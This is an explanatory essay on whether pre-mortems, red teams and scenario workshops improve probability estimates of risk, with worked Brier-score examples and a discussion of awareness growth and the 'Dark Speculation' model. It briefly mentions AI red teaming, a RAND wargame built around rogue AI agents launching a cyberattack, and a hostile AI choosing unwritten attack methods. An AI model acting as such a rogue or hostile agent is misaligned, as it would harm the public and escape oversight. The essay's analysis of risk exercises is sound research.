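# Pre-mortems, red teams and scenario workshops: do they improve estimates of AI risk or only lengthen the list of scenarios?

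## What these exercises are and what calibration means

Pre-mortems, red teams and scenario workshops are group exercises for finding out how a plan, a system or a policy could go wrong before it does. Project managers run pre-mortems at the start of a project. Red teams began in the armed forces and spread to computer security and then to AI. Government foresight units often use scenario workshops, and several research groups now run them on the future of AI.

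Advocates commonly say that these exercises help a group identify more of the ways things could fail ("failure causes") and give it a more realistic sense of the danger. The second effect matters for AI because much of the argument over AI policy depends on risk estimates. A risk estimate is the probability that a person or group gives to a stated bad outcome by a stated date, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

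### The pre-mortem

The research psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*. It rests on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. In an ordinary risk review the team discusses what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem the leader declares that the plan has gone wrong, and the team explains why. A session runs like this:

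1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, unless everyone knows it already.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In an earlier version from Klein's 2003 book, which Anecdote's *The PreMortem* reproduces, the leader pretends to see the fiasco in a crystal ball. The ball is a cheap model, so the cause stays hidden.
3. Each person spends about three minutes writing down, alone, every reason for the failure that comes to mind, including reasons that would normally be impolitic to mention.
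4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. The group keeps going round the table until it has recorded every item on every list.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In the 2003 version the team deals with the two or three worst items at once, leaves the rest for another meeting, and takes the list out again every three or four months.

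In its training sheet *The Pre-Mortem*, the US National Weather Service tells staff to allow about an hour for the exercise. In a session at a technology company, described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, people wrote for two minutes and the leader stopped after three rounds. The biggest problems they raised were organizational, such as getting senior sign-offs in time.

Klein describes a pre-mortem for a project to give military air-campaign planners advanced computer algorithms. A team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would not run easily on certain laptops in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick answers. It then emerged that the developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

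This example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works, because nobody knows whether the laptop problem would have surfaced anyway a month later. It also shows two things a pre-mortem can do, which are easy to confuse. People may think of a cause that had never occurred to them, or they may say aloud something they already knew, as the developers did with their shortcut. Klein emphasizes the second. He thinks projects fail partly because people keep their reservations to themselves during planning. For the first, he cites a 1989 experiment, but as Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, it counted people's reasons without judging their quality.

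### The red team

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, an argument or a system to find its weaknesses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes how a formal one works. A sponsor inside the organization sets the question and the scope, and gives the team authority to examine other people's work. The Ministry prefers a team formed for one plan to a standing team. It suggests four to eight members, with a mix of subject experts and good analytical thinkers who know nothing about the subject.

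The team then examines the plan using techniques that suit it. In an assumptions review, members mark every assumption in the document, including those hidden behind words like "typically" and "generally". They ask what evidence supports each one and when it might be invalid, then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported. In argument mapping, they write each step of the reasoning on a slip of paper, lay the slips out backwards from the conclusion, and mark in red the places where a step does not follow. The team finishes with a written report, a briefing to the sponsor, or both. The Ministry warns that planners may resent the team, and that an unscrupulous sponsor can use it for a "hatchet job".

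In AI, red teaming usually means something narrower. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the term for organized testing that looks for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes that definition and dates the company's use of outside red teams to the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2. Testers typically try to make a model produce harmful output or behave in ways its developers did not intend. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that an exercise in critical thinking has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, and that it overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. This matters for risk estimates because a team that attacks a model learns mostly about that model, while one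 that attacks a whole plan can question any step from a fault to a disaster.

### The scenario workshop

In a scenario workshop, people build and work through detailed stories of possible futures. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), published by the UK Government Office for Science, describes a common version, and the accompanying worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), gives a timed agenda. Participants start with at least ten uncertainties that an earlier workshop judged both important and hard to predict. They turn each one into a line between two opposite outcomes and vote for the two lines that matter most. They then cross those two lines to make a grid of four futures. In the worksheet's example, one line runs from a short pandemic to a long one and the other from cross-border collaboration to nationalism.

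Groups then spend fifteen minutes on each future, describing how work, politics or international relations would differ from today. They name each future and discuss what surprised them, and someone later writes up all four as narratives. GO-Science contrasts this kind of thinking with forecasting and advises facilitators that people should not limit themselves to what seems likely.

Some scenario workshops take the form of a game. *Intelligence Rising*, described in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), usually has eight to twelve players in four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each round, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others are choosing, and it may keep its moves secret. According to the *Intelligence Rising*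 page of CSER, the Cambridge research center where the game took shape, a round represents two years and a session lasts about four hours. A facilitator decides what happens after the teams choose, so the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game's designers and facilitators push its stories in particular directions.

The research organization RAND uses a more tightly scripted format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are behind it. Notetakers record the issues the players argued over and the capabilities and prepared response plans they wished they had. Because the designers wrote the rogue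 AI into the script, the players' decisions provide evidence about how a government might respond, but almost none about how likely such an attack is.

### How the three differ

| Exercise | Who does the imagining | Is failure assumed? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | The team that has to carry out the plan | Yes: the leader announces it at the start | A list of causes and a revised plan |
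| Red team | A separate group with no stake in the plan or system | No: the group has to show a weakness | A report or briefing; for an AI system, examples of it failing |
| Scenario workshop | Invited participants, sometimes playing roles | It depends: a script may impose a crisis, or the story may turn out well or badly | Written futures, or lists of issues and needs |

According to the NWS summary of his views, Klein distinguishes pre-mortems from red teams partly because red teams are outsiders who use a lot of resources and so seldom meet repeatedly. He also distinguishes pre-mortems from ordinary brainstorming about risks. He argues that people in ordinary brainstorming still assume the plan will work, which limits the risks they think of.

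In practice the categories overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the pre-mortem among its red-team techniques, though its version is more laborious than Klein's. The team names the immediate causes of the failure, ideally between two and six, and traces each one back, event by event, to a decision in the plan. Klein's steps, the Ministry's pre-mortem and the GO-Science worksheet all omit writing down how probable failure is.

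### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

To tell whether an exercise improves people's probability estimates, researchers need to score them, usually with the Brier score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, a study in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Each possible outcome is coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities, and a forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts. With two possible outcomes, the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

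Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, a heavy penalty for a confident mistake. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

The rule also gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probability they believe. If the event has a 90% chance, a forecaster who says 90% will average 0.18 over many such events. Saying 100% would average 0.20 and saying 70% would average 0.26, both worse scores.

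A single score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely should occur. In the tournament, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, so those forecasts were poorly calibrated. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

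A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution. Imagine 100 projects, of which 30 will fail. One forecaster gives every project a 30% chance of failure. She is perfectly calibrated, but she has no resolution because her forecasts don't distinguish riskier projects from safer ones. A colleague gives 10% to half the projects, of which five fail, and 50% to the other half, of which 25 fail. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are more informative, so his Brier score is better (0.34, compared with her 0.42; lower is better).

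Mellers and colleagues give the general formula:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is how many of them gave probability fₖ, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and o is the share of all events that happened. The first term measures calibration (lower is better) and the second measures resolution (higher is better). The third depends only on how common the events are, so forecasters can't change it. The formula scores only one outcome of a two-outcome question, while the figures above count both, so they are twice what it gives.

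All of this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Rare events require even more, because accurate and inaccurate forecasts of them get similar scores. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% will have an average score of about 0.020 and one who says 5% will average 0.023, although the second has overstated the risk fivefold. For an AI catastrophe that ends civilization, there can be no series of outcomes to score, so any evidence about accuracy has to come from other questions.

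### A longer list and a better estimate

An invented case shows why the list and the estimate need separate tests. A hospital plans to replace its patient-record software within a year. Of every 100 hospitals in its position, 30 miss the deadline, but the project team does not know this. The team has listed five ways the project could fail and puts the chance of failure at 20%. Over many such hospitals, that estimate would have an average Brier score of 0.44.

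The team holds a pre-mortem, and its list grows to ten causes, all of them real possibilities. The same list could leave the team's expected score better, worse or unchanged. The team might decide it had been too optimistic and move from 20% to 30%, which improves the score from 0.44 to 0.42. Ten vivid stories of disaster might instead alarm everyone and push the estimate to 60%, which worsens the score to 0.60. Or the members might decide that their 20% had already left room for surprises of this sort and keep it, in which case the score stays at 0.44.

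Repairs to the plan can also lower the expected score without any change in judgement. Suppose the team keeps its 20% forecast but fixes several of the problems it found, and hospitals that make those fixes miss the deadline only 20 times in 100. The expected score then drops to 0.32. The exercise has helped the hospital, arguably more than a better forecast would have, but it did so by changing the project. A fair test of forecasting has to hold the plan fixed or use events that the forecasters cannot influence.

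That leaves two questions. Do people who go through one of these exercises find more and better causes of failure than they would by thinking about the plan as usual for the same length of time? And is the probability they then give to failure closer to how often such failures happen?

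## How a newly imagined failure should change a probability

When a pre-mortem turns up a way for the plan to fail that nobody on the team had considered, the team has to decide whether to think failure more likely. The plan itself has not changed, and the team may already have allowed for surprises. Philosophers and economists study this problem as awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility for the first time. They have not agreed on a general rule, but their work shows what the answer depends on.

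### Why ordinary updating does not apply

In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a person has a probability for every proposition under consideration and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. On learning that A is true, the person's new probability for B should equal the old probability of B given A:

new P(B) = old P(A and B) / old P(A)

Suppose the team replacing the hospital's patient-record software thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier will deliver late, and a 6% chance that this will happen and the hospital will miss its deadline. If the supplier delivers late, the probability of missing the deadline becomes 6/10, or 60%.

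Both numbers in that calculation date from before the news, so the team has neither for a cause that no one had thought of. Treating the cause's earlier probability as 0% doesn't work either, because the formula would then divide by zero. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) explains that ordinary evidence shifts probability within a set of possibilities, whereas a new idea changes the set.

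A person can change the set of possibilities they consider in two ways. In an expansion, they add a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. In a refinement, they split an old possibility into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone wondering what film a cinema will show tonight, who has thought of thrillers and comedies in French or German. Realizing that the film could be a drama is an expansion. Realizing that the dialogue could be easy or difficult to follow is a refinement, because it splits each possibility they had already considered in two.

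A new cause of failure can add a possibility or describe an existing one in more detail, depending on what the team had already considered. If the team had considered only success and five specific failures, a sixth failure adds a possibility. If it had also given a probability to "the plan fails in some other way", the sixth failure is a more specific description of something that possibility already covered.

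### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of something new, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as a formula:

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Here π₀ is the person's probability before the discovery, π₁ is the probability after it, and E and F are any two events the person already had in mind. Someone who thinks a thriller twice as likely as a comedy, and then remembers that cinemas also show dramas, should keep that two-to-one ratio. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same idea to sampling, where a person who draws an object of a new kind should keep the relative likelihoods of the kinds already seen.

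The rule determines how to adjust the old probabilities, but not what probability to give the new possibility. If a team decides that a new possibility has a 1.5% chance, it multiplies each of the old probabilities by 0.985 so that they add up to 98.5%. The team has to get the 1.5% from another source, such as an engineering analysis or a record of similar projects.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility bears on how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which had never crossed your mind. You could now reasonably think an affair less likely, relative to a warm friendship,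 than before, but the rule forbids that change.

Refinements can cause the same trouble. In the cinema case, suppose you know that the owner is simple-minded. Once it occurs to you that films differ in how difficult their language is, you expect tonight's film to use easy language. If you also associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now looks more likely relative to a comedy. You already knew about the owner, but you hadn't seen why it mattered. Something similar could easily happen in a pre-mortem. A hospital team may have known for months that its old system is twenty years old, but see why that matters only when it thinks of data transfer as a possible problem.

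Defenders of the rule can reply that the person in these cases first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios intact, and then revises those ratios in light of evidence. Steele and Stefánsson find this division into two steps artificial, because the person receives no new evidence between them. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages, arguing that philosophers first need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes, and only then a rule for extending probabilities to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the original model so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities the person had taken seriously.

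Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios between the old probabilities can stay the same when the discovery has no bearing on how the old possibilities compare. A team assessing a plan should therefore ask whether the new cause changes its view of the causes it already had. If someone points out that the supplier may be close to bankruptcy, for example, late delivery and poor technical support both become more likely, and scaling every old number down by the same factor would be a mistake.

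### The catch-all

A team's total probability of failure usually includes some allowance for causes the team can't name. If the total is 6% and the named causes account for 4%, the other 2% is this allowance, or catch-all. *Unforeseen Evidence* includes a similar device, an event that covers whatever is "not yet understood" and that each discovery then divides.

Some philosophers doubt that this makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson object in their article that a person cannot say what the catch-all contains, and they deny that rationality requires everyone to have one. Their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) defends a more modest version for people who suspect that they have missed something, in which the catch-all stands for a broad class of events that the person expects to be able to describe later. They compare it to "some unusual road incident", which a commuter can weigh when choosing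 between a bicycle and a car without listing specific incidents such as collisions and swooping magpies. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) goes further and argues that the supposed defects of catch-alls give no reason to abandon orthodox Bayesianism, which can treat all awareness growth as refinement.

The modest version is enough for risk estimates. It is also hard to avoid, because if a team's probabilities for success and the named failures add up to 100%, the team has in effect given its catch-all for unnamed failures a probability of zero.

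### One new cause, three totals

Suppose a rail operator is about to switch to new signaling software. Failure means the new system is not running the trains a week after the planned date. For simplicity, each failure has exactly one cause, so the probabilities can be added. The operator assigns 4% to its named causes combined and 2% to a catch-all for unnamed causes, which makes the probability of failure 6% and of success 94%. A workshop then finds a new cause, which the operator's engineers judge 1.5% likely. The operator could do three things with that number.

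| | Before the workshop | Taken out of the catch-all | Simply added | Treated as wholly new, with everything old scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named causes | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3.94% |
| New cause | none | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Catch-all | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.97% |
| Success | 94% | 94% | 92.5% | 92.59% |
| **Total failure** | **6%** | **6%** | **7.5%** | **7.41%** |

Taking the new cause's probability out of the 2% catch-all is right if the catch-all was meant to cover discoveries of this kind. For example, the operator may have set it aside for unforeseen technical faults, and the workshop found one. The operator now knows more about how the switch might fail, which may help to prevent it, but has no new reason to think failure more likely. This is even clearer if the 6% came from a record of similar projects, because that record counts failures from every cause, including those nobody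 predicted. Naming a new cause is not by itself evidence that the 6% was too low. Experiments on listing causes have found that people often skip the subtraction and raise the total.

Simple addition is right when all of the new cause's probability comes from cases previously counted as successes. Suppose the operator's 2% covered only technical faults, and someone points out that the drivers might refuse to use a system that works perfectly. The operator had been counting those cases as successes, so 1.5 points move from success to failure and the chance of a technical fault stays at 6%.

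A coin example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, quoted by Steele and Stefánsson, has the same structure. In it, you think a fair coin will land heads or lion face up, with a 50% chance of each. You then learn that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead of the lion. Your probability for the lion should fall, but your probability for heads should stay at 50%. The lion corresponds to success, and heads to the old causes of failure.

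Scaling down all the old probabilities is right when the new cause would prevent all the old outcomes equally. Suppose there is a 1.5% chance that the safety regulator withdraws permission before the switch begins, ending the project. The old probabilities apply in the other 98.5% of cases, so the old failures now have a probability of 0.985 × 6% = 5.91%, and the total is 7.41%. This is the Karni and Vierø rule applied to a possibility that the catch-all, "something else goes wrong", had not covered. If the catch-all had covered it, the same rule would leave the total at 6%, because the catch-all would be one of the old possibilities and would keep its 2%, now divided between the new cause and the remaining unnamed causes. The two sides of this disagreement may therefore follow the same rule and differ only over whether the original 2% included the new cause.

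When probabilities are small, adding and scaling give nearly the same answer, so what matters is whether to subtract from the catch-all. When probabilities are large, all three methods give different answers. If old failures had a probability of 40% and a wholly new cause had 30%, adding would give a total of 70% and scaling would give 58%.

This only works if, before the workshop, the team writes down its catch-all probability for failures it hasn't listed. Otherwise people can claim afterwards that the total did or didn't already include a newly imagined failure, depending on whether they want the total to stay the same or rise.

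### When a find should also enlarge the catch-all

Discovering a new cause can change the team's view of how much it is still missing. If the new cause had a probability of 3%, it would exceed the 2% catch-all. Even if the operator cut the catch-all to zero, the total would rise to 7%, and it would be strange to do that just after the team had learned that its allowance for surprises was too small.

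A find that does fit within the catch-all may also suggest that the catch-all was too small. Suppose a newcomer with no knowledge of railways noticed the 1.5% cause within ten minutes. The specialists ought to wonder what else they have overlooked. They might take the 1.5% out of the catch-all, leaving 0.5%, and then raise the remainder back to 2% because there now seem to be more unnamed causes than they had thought. The total would be 7.5%, the same as with simple addition but for a different reason. If capable people searched for a long time and found only trivial problems, the specialists could justify lowering the catch-all to perhaps 1%, for a total of 5%.

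Steele and Stefánsson suggest using past surprises to judge how large the catch-all should be. People who have repeatedly overlooked important possibilities should expect to do so again in situations of similar novelty or complexity. Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on anything like the necessary scale. A policymaker might favor the scheme, judging by every outcome she can describe, and still reject it because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been bad. That history gives her a reason for a substantial catch-all but no exact figure, and two people could interpret it very differently.

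A group can use the overlap between lists that people wrote separately, as in Klein's pre-mortem, to estimate roughly how many causes of failure it has missed. Suppose one person lists ten causes and another lists eight, with four in common. The second person found four of the first person's ten, or 40%. If all causes were equally easy to find, the second person's eight would be about 40% of all causes, which suggests 20 in total. The two lists together name 14, so about six are missing. Some causes are much harder to think of than others, so the real number is probably higher. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the missing causes are, and six of them could have a combined probability of 0.01% or 10%.

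### Why the length of the list is weak evidence

If a workshop facilitator asks for ten ways a plan could fail, the participants will usually think of ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Readers can therefore learn little about the plan from the length of the list.

Suppose the operator of the rail project thinks there is an 80% chance that the project is sound, with a 4% risk of failure, and a 20% chance that it is shaky, with a 14% risk. The overall probability of failure is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%. Suppose also that workshops find at least ten possible causes of failure for 95% of sound projects and 98% of shaky ones. If the operator's workshop finds at least ten, the chance that the project is shaky rises from 20% to 20.5%, and the probability of failure from 6% to 6.05%.

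A more selective test is far more informative. Suppose engineers who did not attend the workshop check the list and confirm at least one serious new fault in 60% of shaky projects but only 10% of sound ones. If they confirm one in this project, the chance that it is shaky rises to 60% and the probability of failure to 10%. If they don't, the chance that it is shaky falls to 10% and the probability of failure to 5%. The operator should expect a confirmed fault 20% of the time, so its average estimate after the check is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%, the same as its estimate before the check.

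That equality has to hold for a consistent forecaster, and Steele and Stefánsson extend it to awareness growth as Awareness Reflection. If people expect the only change between now and later to be that they become aware of more, their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. They may expect to change their minds, but they should not be able to predict the direction on balance. In one example, a person gives sunshine 40%, cloud 40% and some unnamed weather 20%. She expects that once she can name the third kind, she will give sunshine either 60% or 20%, with equal chances, and cloud the reverse. The average for each is still 40%, so she is consistent, even though she is certain to break the rule about keeping old ratios.

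Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle partly with an argument about betting. In its simplest version, the operator rates failure at 6% today but is certain to rate it at 9% after the workshop. Today it would sell a ticket for $6 that pays the holder $100 if the project fails. After the workshop it would buy the ticket back for $9, losing $3 whether or not the project fails. If the operator trusts the judgement it will have after the workshop, it should move to 9% now.

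The principle does not apply when people expect something to distort their thinking. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of mind-altering drugs. Two hours of vivid disaster stories might have a similar but milder effect. If estimates go up after every workshop, whatever the plan, then either participants started too low and could have corrected this without attending, or the workshop pushes their estimates too high. We can't tell which from the increase alone. Estimates should change in response to a result that could have come out otherwise, such as the discovery of a serious fault in a part of the plan that everyone had thought safe, or a search that finds no serious faults.

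Steele and Stefánsson think scenario planning can be useful even if it leaves the total unchanged. They suggest that its aim is to cover the whole range of possibilities coarsely, so that later discoveries only fill in detail. In the GO-Science worksheet's four-future grids, for example, every future falls somewhere on two axes, so any new story belongs in one of the four boxes. But a discovery could still change how likely each box is.

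### A formal model for AI catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating the risk of catastrophe from the most advanced AI systems is that analysts cannot list the events that might happen. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster stories and another group, working separately, assign a probability and a cost to each.

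Carpenter and colleagues take their model from terrorism insurance. US law requires insurers to assess their exposure to attacks that have never happened. One scenario in a 2024 request for data describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, and specifies the date, hour, wind speed and wind direction. From these details, insurers estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' medical expenses, but they do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. The precedent therefore shows that underwriters can price the damage from an imagined event. Carpenter and colleagues also want them to estimate its probability, which is harder.

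In the model, every possible catastrophe belongs to one of three groups: events nobody has imagined, events somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and events that people have observed. Events can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but never back. Each round of the process goes as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including the actors, the sequence of steps and the points at which someone could have prevented it.
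2. A community of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their figures for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events into a "process-knowable risk estimate".
5. The agency publishes the story and the new estimate, then writes another story.

The expected loss per year from each kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose one kind of AI accident has happened about once every ten years and costs $200 million on average, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined kind would happen once in 100 years and cost $3 billion, which adds $30 million a year and brings the combined estimate to $50 million a year.

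Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on observed history and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. With λ for the underwriters' estimate of an imagined event's frequency and ξ for its average cost, the analyst's error is:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

An analyst who notices a third of the imagined risk in the example would report $30 million, which is $20 million too low. One who notices none of it would report $20 million. Either would also underestimate how widely losses could vary. If analysts gradually get better at noticing such risks on their own, organized speculation has its greatest advantage in the early rounds.

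### What the result depends on

Carpenter and colleagues claim that the process yields "more complete and better calibrated risk estimates" than history alone. The completeness follows almost directly from the setup, because one analyst counts a category of risk that the other mostly ignores. The calibration claim depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is about the underwriters' accuracy. The formula above treats their estimate as the correct answer, so an analyst who ignores their work is wrong by definition. Carpenter and colleagues assume that this analyst cannot estimate the imagined risk better than the speculators can. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that these errors average out to zero. If the errors lean in one direction, the result can reverse. Suppose the true cost of the imagined accident is $30 million a year, as before,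 but the underwriters put it at $90 million. Their estimate is now $60 million too high, while the estimate that ignores the accident is only $30 million too low. In this example, speculation makes the estimate less accurate once the underwriters overstate the imagined risk by more than a factor of two. There are no claims data to reveal such an error for events that have never happened.

The comparison also excludes unimagined events, on the grounds that nobody can detect them. The historical analyst therefore has no proper catch-all, like a rail operator who puts failure at 4% because the named causes add up to 4%. Imagining more causes is bound to improve on that estimate, but it would be harder to improve on the estimate of an operator who had already kept 2% for surprises. Carpenter and colleagues recognize part of this problem in a footnote, where they note that people who speculate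 may become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not imagined, while those who don't may assume that the unknown risk is very large. They also note that each imagined event comes out of the unimagined group, just as each new cause is subtracted from the catch-all in the rail example. But the published estimate leaves out the unimagined group, so it can rise as people imagine more events even if the total risk has not changed.

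Several other simplifications matter less for this comparison. In the model, catastrophes arrive independently, whereas Carpenter and colleagues expect real ones to cluster, for instance after someone discovers a new method of attack. They also warn that storytellers may favor dramatic events or ones they already understand, and that a hostile AI system might choose methods nobody had written about.

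### Restraining inflated fears

Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite danger, that a frightening story leads a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. Their main safeguard is to separate the writers from the underwriters. The writers can make a story as terrible as they like, because they don't decide how probable it is. The underwriters, who have no stake in the story, can judge its probability to be close to zero. In most workshops the same people do both jobs, often within the same hour.

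Whether this works depends on the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues examine a case in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and find that speculation can then trigger a false alarm that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset a bad one. In the more favorable case, they assume that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows. They attribute this to experience, expertise and capacity without explaining how underwriters would achieve it. But underwriters have the least experience with the largest AI disasters. Separating the two roles removes the bias that comes from the writer's attachment to the story, but an underwriter can still find the story too convincing.

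*Dark Speculation* contains proofs and illustrative stories but no trial. The proofs concern the average and spread of estimated losses, and nobody has yet compared probabilities from the process with how often the events occurred. Carpenter and colleagues say that the best way to find out whether the process is useless is to try it. A fair trial would use events common enough to score, such as outages and cyberattacks, and would compare the underwriters' estimates with those of analysts who have the historical record and a sensible catch-all category.

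## Experiments on how many causes of failure people find

A cause of failure can change a risk estimate only if somebody thinks of it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people think of more causes for an event when they imagine that it has already happened, and some have compared pre-mortems with other ways of looking for risks. Most of these researchers counted ideas. A few asked experts to judge the ideas, and one team also checked them against what had gone wrong in a real project.

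### The 1989 study

Advocates of the pre-mortem usually cite *Back to the future* (1989), an article by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on how people explain events. According to Collins's summary, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

If each person gains that much, the team's gain depends on how many of the extra causes are duplicates. Suppose five people each list ten ways a project could fail, and the team has 25 different causes after removing duplicates. Imagining the failure then adds three items to each list, or 15 in total. The team still has 25 causes if colleagues had already listed all 15, but it has 40, an increase of 60%, if all 15 are new and different from each other.

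### Certainty and the past tense

Telling people that a project has failed places the failure in the past and removes any doubt that it happens. The 30% difference that Collins describes is between a past event that is certain and a future event that is uncertain, so it includes the effects of both changes. An experiment can separate them by adding one group that explains an event that will definitely happen and another that explains an event that may already have happened.

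The extra reasons probably come mainly from treating the failure as certain. People asked why a project might fail can wonder whether it will, and they may leave out causes that seem unlikely. If they are told it did fail, they only have to explain why, so they can include unlikely causes. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, who tested in 2010 how a pre-mortem affects confidence in a plan, also credited certainty, along with the focus on failure.

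Using the past tense may lead people to give more detail. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, describe a 1973 experiment by Bavelas in which one group read that a professor "will take" a six-week trip to Europe, another read that he "took" one, and both wrote his itinerary. The second group's itineraries were more detailed, while the first group's were shorter, more fanciful and less sensible. Both groups could treat the trip as definite, so this comparison comes closer to testing tense alone, although any statement about the future leaves some doubt. But Bavelas measured how fully people described a trip, not how many causes they could find for a failure.

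Rollier and Turner take their explanation from the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who suggested that people who treat a future event as finished can picture at least one way it came about. Some of the steps will resemble things that have happened to them, and remembering those things helps them think of further steps. A nurse who hears that the hospital's new record system failed might picture a queue at reception on the first morning, remember a similar queue at her last hospital, and then recall that nobody there had trained the night staff. If she were asked only whether the new system might fail, she might never think of the queue.

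Research on how people imagine the future gives this account some support. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) describes four experiments comparing thoughts about future and past events. People reported that future events, such as ordering a pizza, were more like each other and more like a typical case than past ones. If people also imagine future failures as typical failures, they will tend to list the standard causes. It is less clear that it helps to pretend the failure has already happened, because people in a pre-mortem have no real memory of it. They can draw on memories of other projects, but they could do that without pretending.

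STVP, Stanford University's entrepreneurship program, gives a motivational explanation in which people take the task more seriously because an event that "did happen" seems more concrete and more likely than one that "might happen". Rollier and Turner found some evidence against this when, after each session of their experiment, they asked participants 12 questions about the scenarios they had read. Participants did not find scenarios written in the past tense more realistic, easier to visualize or more likely.

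### A trial with professional planners

That experiment is one of the few in which someone judged the ideas as well as counting them. The 64 participants averaged 20 years of business experience. About two-thirds worked for a large information-processing company, and the rest were business-school faculty who consulted for it. Each person did two sessions of about an hour, playing the head of strategic planning at a software company in one and at a disk-drive manufacturer in the other.

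In the forward-looking session, participants read three scenarios about the future of the industry and wrote down the strategies they would adopt. In the backward-looking session, they imagined that six years had passed, read scenarios in the past tense, and explained what the company had done to succeed. Rollier and Turner varied the order of the sessions and which company participants considered in each.

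Participants wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward. This 11% increase is statistically significant but much smaller than 30%. They also listed conditions that the company should monitor, with almost identical averages of 2.5 and 2.6.

Two retired corporate planning executives then rated all 128 plans on 18 questions about how comprehensive, credible and consistent they were, and none of the 18 showed a significant difference. The judges also counted the statements specific enough to carry out, excluding vague ones such as "increase market share", and scored each from zero to ten. Looking back made no significant difference to the number of usable statements or their average score. It did raise the total score, as expected when there are more statements to add up. Rollier and Turner describe the backward-looking plans in their abstract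 as rated higher overall, but concede in their discussion that they found little sign of better ideas. The two judges agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.35), so their ratings could have missed a modest improvement.

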